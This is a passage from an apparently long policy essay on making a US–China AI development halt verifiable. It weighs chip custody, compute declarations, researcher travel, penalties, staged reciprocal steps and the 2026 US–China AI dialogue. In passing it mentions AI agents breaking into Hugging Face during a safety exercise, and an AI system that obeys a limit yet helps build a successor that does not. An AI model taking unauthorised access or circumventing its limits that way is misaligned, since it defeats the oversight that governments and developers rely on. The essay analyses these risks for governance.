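But V may grow. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem, in which a commitment made today has to hold in a future where AI has made the state much richer and stronger. A penalty of 5 could deter the state while V is 4, but not if V rose to 40.

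A state that has really stopped is not gaining that kind of power, so the problem is smaller, but the temptation to restart can still grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the follower starts six months behind the leader and both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, while one that cheated after two years would need less than six. Gan chose these inputs as illustrations, not estimates. Even so, a penalty large enough to deter cheating when a halt began might be too small two years later.

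Cancelling chip orders is therefore useful, even though it proved nothing in the earlier example. A government that stopped adding chips would keep its breakout time from shrinking, whatever its motives.

Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. They show that the rival should hold back only if the chance of a restrained state turning aggressive is at most c divided by the rival's loss if that happened. With c at 6 and a loss of 30, the limit is 20%. Similarly, a rival might need 80% confidence before it matches a halt. Even if it was certain that Xi was sincere today, its confidence that the halt would last could not exceed 75% if it thought there was a 25% chance that he or a successor would restart early.

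Repeated costs help with this problem, even though they don't separate honest from dishonest states in the model. A government that pays every month to have its chips counted has to decide every month whether to continue. If a new leader stopped paying, the rival would at least have a warning.

### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest's other approach is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it very hard or impossible to break the promise later. This would deal with both power shifts and type shifts, because it would no longer matter what the state wanted.

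Their main example is building AI systems that can't or won't help to attack another country, but they find serious obstacles. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that no other system existed. An AI system that obeyed the limit might also help to build a successor that didn't.

The simplest way to close off the option of resuming after a halt is to destroy chips, as the Americans and Soviets destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty. But China makes its own chips. The central estimate of Huawei's output is about 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough to replace a destroyed cluster of 100,000 in three months. Destroying chips would prevent a restart for long only if the factories stopped too.

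### Giving up the use of chips

A less drastic step would be to convert training centres to other work, such as answering customers' questions. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are and in private hands if monitors confirmed that they did only permitted work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that special hardware could one day restrict chips to running models, or to training models that an international authority had approved.

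Without monitors or special hardware, a conversion is little more than a software change that an operator could undo in hours, so a deceiver would give up almost nothing by making one. Replacing the fast connections between chips with slow ones would take longer to undo, but outsiders would need to enter the building to confirm the change.

A promise to move staff has the same weakness. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used its delay to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following. It also reports that smaller research has continued and will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic could move its staff back at any time, and outsiders know of the moves mainly because the company announced them.

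Switching the chips off would be far more convincing. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, with states powering down or disconnecting their chips and letting a rival's inspectors check. Infrared satellite images could also show that a site had gone cold. But the state would lose all income from those chips. If 100,000 of them cost $3 billion and become obsolete in five years, leaving them idle would waste $600 million a year, before counting lost sales.

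Patell and Guest suggest a cheaper version, in which a state keeps its chips in a foreign country and uses them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could last indefinitely, so the state couldn't wait to get its chips back and then cheat. Foreign governments could easily see the chips arrive, and the state couldn't bring them home without the host's consent.

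China would need a host that both it and the United States trusted, which might be hard to find. China would also be reluctant to send smuggled chips.

Giving up part of its compute would also do little to set China back. If it sent a million of its roughly 2.4 million H100-equivalents abroad, the 1.4 million left at home would be enough for fourteen frontier training runs at once. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each advance takes several times more compute than the last, so an American laboratory that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. If the same holds for China, losing half its compute would set it back by a little over three months, the earlier estimate of the time per doubling.

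Chips held abroad would work mostly as a deposit that the state would forfeit if it cheated. A million of them would be worth about $30 billion, a serious loss for any government today, but that might look small to a leadership that expected to dominate the world economy by cheating.

### Giving up secrecy

A government could publish how much computing each of its large data centres does and for what purpose. A deceptive government could invent the figures, and in an opaque state no newspaper or auditor would be free to check them. The lie could still be exposed later, because each false figure has to match the site's electricity use, its chip purchases and what its staff remember, and a single defector could show that it was false.

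Records would be more convincing if the government couldn't choose which ones to publish. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) argues that a state sending a signal normally has to give up enough to put off imitators, but that it can give up less if it binds itself in advance, for example through a law or an automated system. Chinese law would bind Beijing only weakly. A sealed meter that sent its readings abroad every hour would be better, because the government couldn't hold back bad readings without switching it off.

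The state could easily switch it off, but people would notice. In August 2023, after youth unemployment reached a record, China stopped publishing the figure for several months, and newspapers around the world reported the gap.

Letting researchers travel and publish would be riskier for a deceiver, because any of them might talk. Suppose a secret project employed 300 people, and each one allowed to travel had a 1% chance per year of telling a foreigner about it. If all of them could travel, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would talk within a year. If only 20 could travel, the chance would be 18%. A deceiver would therefore let most researchers go abroad but keep the secret project's staff at home.

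Foreigners would learn more if they could identify the people whose movements mattered, such as the engineers who ran a company's last large training run. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports in 2025. Returning those passports just after a halt began would be a better sign than a general statement that researchers were free to travel. A government could quickly take the passports away again, but it could not easily bring back researchers who had already left.

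This openness would hurt an honest state too, since foreign companies would recruit some of its best people. For China that might be a serious loss.

The government could also invite foreign evaluators to test its companies' models. Foreigners can already download many Chinese models, so an invitation would add something only if it covered unreleased ones. Even then, a deceiver could hide its best model, because testing the others can't show that no better one exists.

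Evaluations could still make cheating less profitable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a developer could not release a secretly trained model without revealing the training. If evaluators compared each new public model with the declared training runs, a secret model would be hard to sell. That might deter a company that needed the income, but it would not deter an army, or a laboratory that wanted the model only to help build the next one.

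### Accepting punishment

Beijing could publicly punish a favoured company for breaking its slowdown order, which would be evidence that the order existed and that officials were enforcing it. A large fine on a national champion would be visible everywhere and would also hurt the government, which benefits from the jobs and prestige the company creates.

But a government with a secret project could punish a company that had nothing to do with it. Foreigners would also wonder whether the stated offence was the real reason. In April 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and many people saw the case as political because its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators a few months earlier. By February 2025 Xi was shaking Ma's hand at a televised meeting, so even a famous punishment may last only a few years.

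A punishment would be better evidence if regulators published what the company had trained, how they found out and what had happened to the chips, because foreign governments could then check the account against their own intelligence. CSET's brief argues that a commitment is more credible when government and industry send matching messages. A company that announced a giant training cluster in the same month as the punishment would undo much of the effect.

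The other possibility is for a state to agree in advance to a penalty for cheating. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any participant complained to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could not protect Iran from the sanctions. The same rule could work against China, even though China has a veto.

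Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the UN sanctions returned that September, but China and Russia refused to recognise them. An automatic penalty can therefore fail if important countries decline to apply it.

Like audience costs, the penalty deters cheating only if the rival is likely to discover the cheating in time. Beijing would also have to worry about false alarms and about an American government triggering the penalty for its own reasons, so it would probably want a neutral body to decide whether a breach had occurred.

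China has in effect already exposed itself to one large penalty, because it holds hundreds of billions of dollars in American government bonds, which Washington could freeze, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022. But Beijing can reduce that exposure by selling the bonds, and has been doing so for years.

| Step | Visibility abroad | Cost to a deceiver | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
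| Converting training centres | Poor, unless the site goes cold | Low for a software change, high if the chips are off | Hours for software, longer for wiring |
| Chips in foreign custody | Good | High only if most chips go | Hard, because the host must agree |
| Publishing compute records | Good for the figures, poor for their truth | Low until someone can check them | Easy, but people would notice |
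| Letting researchers travel and publish | Good for known researchers | High if the secret project's staff can go | Easy, except for those already abroad |
| Inviting foreign evaluators | Good for the models they see | Low, because it can hide its best model | Easy, but people would notice |
| Punishing a favoured firm | Good | Low if the firm isn't part of the secret project | Possible within a few years |
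| Accepting penalties in advance | Good | The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection | Hard if the penalty is automatic |

These ratings are judgements, since no state has tried any of the steps to prove an AI halt. Foreign custody and automatic penalties look hardest to fake and to undo, but Beijing would also find them hardest to accept. Opening travel looks like the best of the less demanding steps. It needs no new technology or treaty, and a deceptive state can't do it fully without risking exposure.

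### A pause by a state that is short of chips

A sceptic could object that China would give up little by promising not to train the largest models, because it has so few chips that it could hardly train them anyway. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that American companies want the most capable systems whatever they cost, while Chinese companies try to reach as many users as possible with cheaper models that are good enough. If he is right, an honest China and a deceitful one would give up almost the same small amount by pausing at the frontier, and a rival would learn nothing from the pause.

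A shortage makes each chip more valuable. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as limiting how fast even American companies can expand. A Chinese company has fewer chips and more trouble replacing them, so it loses more by leaving one idle.

I think the reply is right about idle chips, but a pause doesn't have to leave any idle. A company that cancelled a 58-day training run on 100,000 chips would free 5.8 million chip-days for serving customers, which Lohn says Chinese companies most want to do. The chip shortage would then make the pause cheaper, and perhaps even profitable.

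The reply holds for steps that take chips out of use, such as switching them off, but a chip shortage raises the cost of those steps for an honest state too. If switching off its chips would cost an honest China 7 and being believed is worth only 6, it would refuse, and Washington might take the refusal as a sign of guilt. Chips under joint guard, or abroad with remote access, avoid much of this problem because they can still serve customers. An honest company would keep most of its income, while a deceiver would still lose its training run.

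A chip shortage can also end. If Huawei's output rose or Washington relaxed its export controls, a pause that had required little sacrifice from China would start to require a great deal. Continuing the pause after that would be much better evidence of sincerity than the original announcement.

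## Exchanging restraint in stages

Beijing is unlikely to start with a step as drastic as sending its chips abroad. A government could instead take a step that risks little, wait for its rival's response, and take a slightly larger step if the rival responds well.

### Osgood's method

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. Without waiting for a deal, one state announces a series of small concessions, carries them out on schedule, and invites the other side to reciprocate. It keeps its early promises even if the other side is slow to respond. The other side must be able to see each concession, and none may leave the first state unable to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the concessions grow. If it takes advantage, the first state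 does just enough to cancel the gain and then tries again.

President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Within two months the two countries agreed on a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had just frightened both, so the speech may have contributed little.

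In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar promise eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty or inspections, although Washington later complained that Russia had not fully kept its promise. Bush could go first because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so he would have lost little if Moscow had cheated. The United States had not reciprocated when Gorbachev halted nuclear tests in 1985.

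### Why several small steps can do more than one promise

A rival should match a step if the odds that the other side is honest exceed L/G, the possible loss divided by the possible gain. A rival that is 40% confident has odds of 2 to 3, so it can accept any step whose possible loss is less than two-thirds of the possible gain. It can't yet accept a full halt whose possible loss is four times the possible gain.

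Suppose 90% of honest governments and 60% of cheating ones would carry out each step. Each completed step then multiplies the odds that the government is honest by 1.5, and the rival's confidence rises from 40% to 50%, 60%, 69%, 77% and 84%. Five steps could persuade the rival as much as the full halt would.

This assumes that each step is an independent test. If the same patient cheats would complete all five, the later steps leave confidence at 50%. So the steps have to get progressively harder to fake.

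Repeated exchanges also give both sides future cooperation to lose. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 unit a month to a state that values each month at 95% of the one before. All the future months together are worth 19 units, so the state would not cheat for a gain of 10 if it expected its rival to catch it at once. If the rival took six months to notice, the state would lose about 14, which is still more than it would gain. If the rival took two years, the state would lose only about 5.5, and cheating would be worthwhile. Cheating would also be worthwhile if the gain was so large that the state no longer needed its rival's cooperation.

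### A possible sequence for AI

| Step | What the other side would learn | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Whether the state admits embarrassing failures | News of the other side's incidents while it hides its own |
| Shared testing practice | Which abilities it considers dangerous, and how well it can test for them | Better tests, and some idea of what the other side can't detect |
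| Declared compute | Whether its list of data centres matches what satellites show | A map of the other side's data centres |
| Short joint halt | Whether an order reaches the companies | Progress during the halt and while the other side restarts |
| Inspections | What the chips are doing at the inspected sites | Technical secrets, and cover for work elsewhere |

Incident notices would warn each country about AI systems that have done something dangerous. In July nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a notice. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents.

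The victim of a break-in can often detect it without being told, so each side could check part of the other's record. Suppose China independently detected four American incidents in a year. If Washington reported only half of its incidents and didn't know which ones China had detected, the chance that it had reported all four would be about 6%.

The two sides could start shared testing with a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. They would each run their own tests and compare results, without exposing any secret model. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, suggests that both countries also publish their latest research on keeping AI systems under control. It argues that publishing could be worthwhile for the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might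 use the research to make their own models safer.

A cheating government has almost no reason to refuse either of these steps. If 90% of honest governments and 85% of cheating ones would take part, seeing a government take part would raise a rival's confidence that it is honest only from 40% to 41%. The steps are still useful because staff on each side get to know their counterparts, and each government gains a way to ask about a suspicious signal later.

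Declared compute would be a better test. Each country could list its data centres above 10 megawatts, the size at which satellites can find them fairly reliably. Suppose China had 200 such sites, American analysts already knew of 50, and Beijing didn't know which 50. If Beijing left five sites off its list at random, there would be a 77% chance that the analysts knew of at least one. The real chance would be lower, because a cheat would try to omit the sites that were hardest to see. Beijing would probably refuse to declare where its chips came from, because some are smuggled, but a list of buildings and their power capacity could leave that out.

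A joint halt might last 60 days and cover large training runs. Analysts would see what a real halt looks like in their own data, which would help them judge later ones. The first halt would be weak evidence of restraint, though. A frontier run on 100,000 chips takes about two months, so a company with enough warning could finish one before the halt and use the 60 days to prepare the next. Each renewal would make scheduling around the halt harder and would require a fresh decision from both governments.

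Inspections could begin at one site in each country, ideally one with few military customers. The main problem by then might be delay. If each stage took six months, starting now, inspectors would arrive in the middle of 2029, several generations of models later. The two governments could save time by overlapping the stages, for example by negotiating inspection rules while exchanging lists of data centres.

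### The right to resume

A rival can make a halt safer for itself by reserving the right to restart as soon as it finds good evidence of cheating. It would have to keep its chips installed, its research teams together and a saved copy of any unfinished model.

Suppose American companies were six months ahead when both countries stopped, China cheated by continuing at its old pace, and Washington needed three months to notice and one to restart. The companies would still be two months ahead. If the Chinese project was using AI to do research twice as fast, it would make eight months of progress in those four months and end up two months in front. To stay ahead, Washington would have to notice and restart in less than three months.

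The right to resume therefore protects a rival least when a cheater gains ground fastest. A rival that restarts recovers its old pace but not the lost months, and the gap will keep widening if the cheater's AI continues to speed up the cheater's research. A long halt also weakens this protection if both countries keep adding chips.

Staying ready to resume also creates a diplomatic problem, because idle American clusters with full staffs would look to Beijing like preparation for a breakout. The two sides could reduce this worry by agreeing to give a month's notice before restarting, unless they had evidence of a breach.

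They would also need a rule for handling weak evidence, so that one false alarm didn't end an honest halt. Washington could first ask Beijing about a suspicious site through the incident channel. If it didn't get a good answer, it could go back one stage, perhaps by allowing medium-sized training runs again. Osgood's rule of doing only enough to cancel the other side's gain would apply here too.

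### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They announced the terms after meeting in Washington on 24 September. The White House published the American text as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

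The fact sheet also announced a channel for incidents and promised another exchange "by November 2026". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which is nearly identical but uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither text mentions an AI slowdown.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, The Straits Times reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 16 November, before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

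When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said China and the United States should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

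Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC about the pledge on military decisions, which VOA reports does not appear in any written statement. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi called for human control of AI in general, which is vaguer. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put the agreement in writing.

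The two governments have agreed to the first step in the sequence above without working out how it will operate, and have talked about the second. Neither has publicly proposed declaring compute, halting together or admitting inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

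The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and one analyst told CNA that this made it harder for Trump to deliver what he had promised.

### How Beijing explains its position

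Chinese leaders do talk about losing control of AI. Xi said that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control" when he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China sponsors, according to the Center for American Progress. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

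All of this is compatible with developing AI at full speed. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He wants evidence and markets to set the pace, according to the Russian report *Chinese experts rejected the West's calls to slow AI* (72news, 2026).

On 21 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls for a slowdown. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, and that all parties should promote AI's open and inclusive development. The Russian state outlet Sputnik carried his remarks in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article republished from China's Global Times.

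The same article presents the argument that calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Amodei's request for tighter chip controls is a fair reason to doubt his plan as an offer to Beijing, but it doesn't affect whether the danger he describes is real.

In September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions for talks, which many observers took as Beijing's own. The first was to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was for Washington to show, for instance through outside audits, that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks that the first condition is the right place to begin and that the United States has mostly met the second.

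Beijing might want a deal because the Communist Party probably believes it can manage its own AI companies, and so has more to fear from an American company that rushes out a dangerous model. If so, American incident notices would be useful to Beijing even if China never slowed down.

### The American argument over going first

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Bessent had said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Ma makes much the same prediction about the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

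ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without a Chinese promise, because Chinese companies depend on American progress. The first of two policies it considers would restrict what American companies put into development, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI for AI research. ChinaTalk predicts that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

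The second policy would make companies test finished models for longer before releasing them. If copying and other ways of following the leader save Chinese companies about six months, an extra six-month delay would deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap might stay the same or even widen.

The argument depends on how much China gains by following, which is uncertain. OpenAI says testers trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If defences like this hold, Chinese companies already have less to copy, and a delay would take less away from them. But copying may be hardest to stop in coding, because customers have to see the code and actions a model produces. Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, which also matters most for AI that does AI research.

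A policy that the United States would adopt for its own benefit also does little to reassure Beijing. If a release delay protected the American lead, Washington would be as likely to impose one to stay ahead as to slow the race, and companies could keep improving their models in private. A limit on compute or automated research would set the United States back more and would be better evidence of restraint, provided that Beijing could check it.
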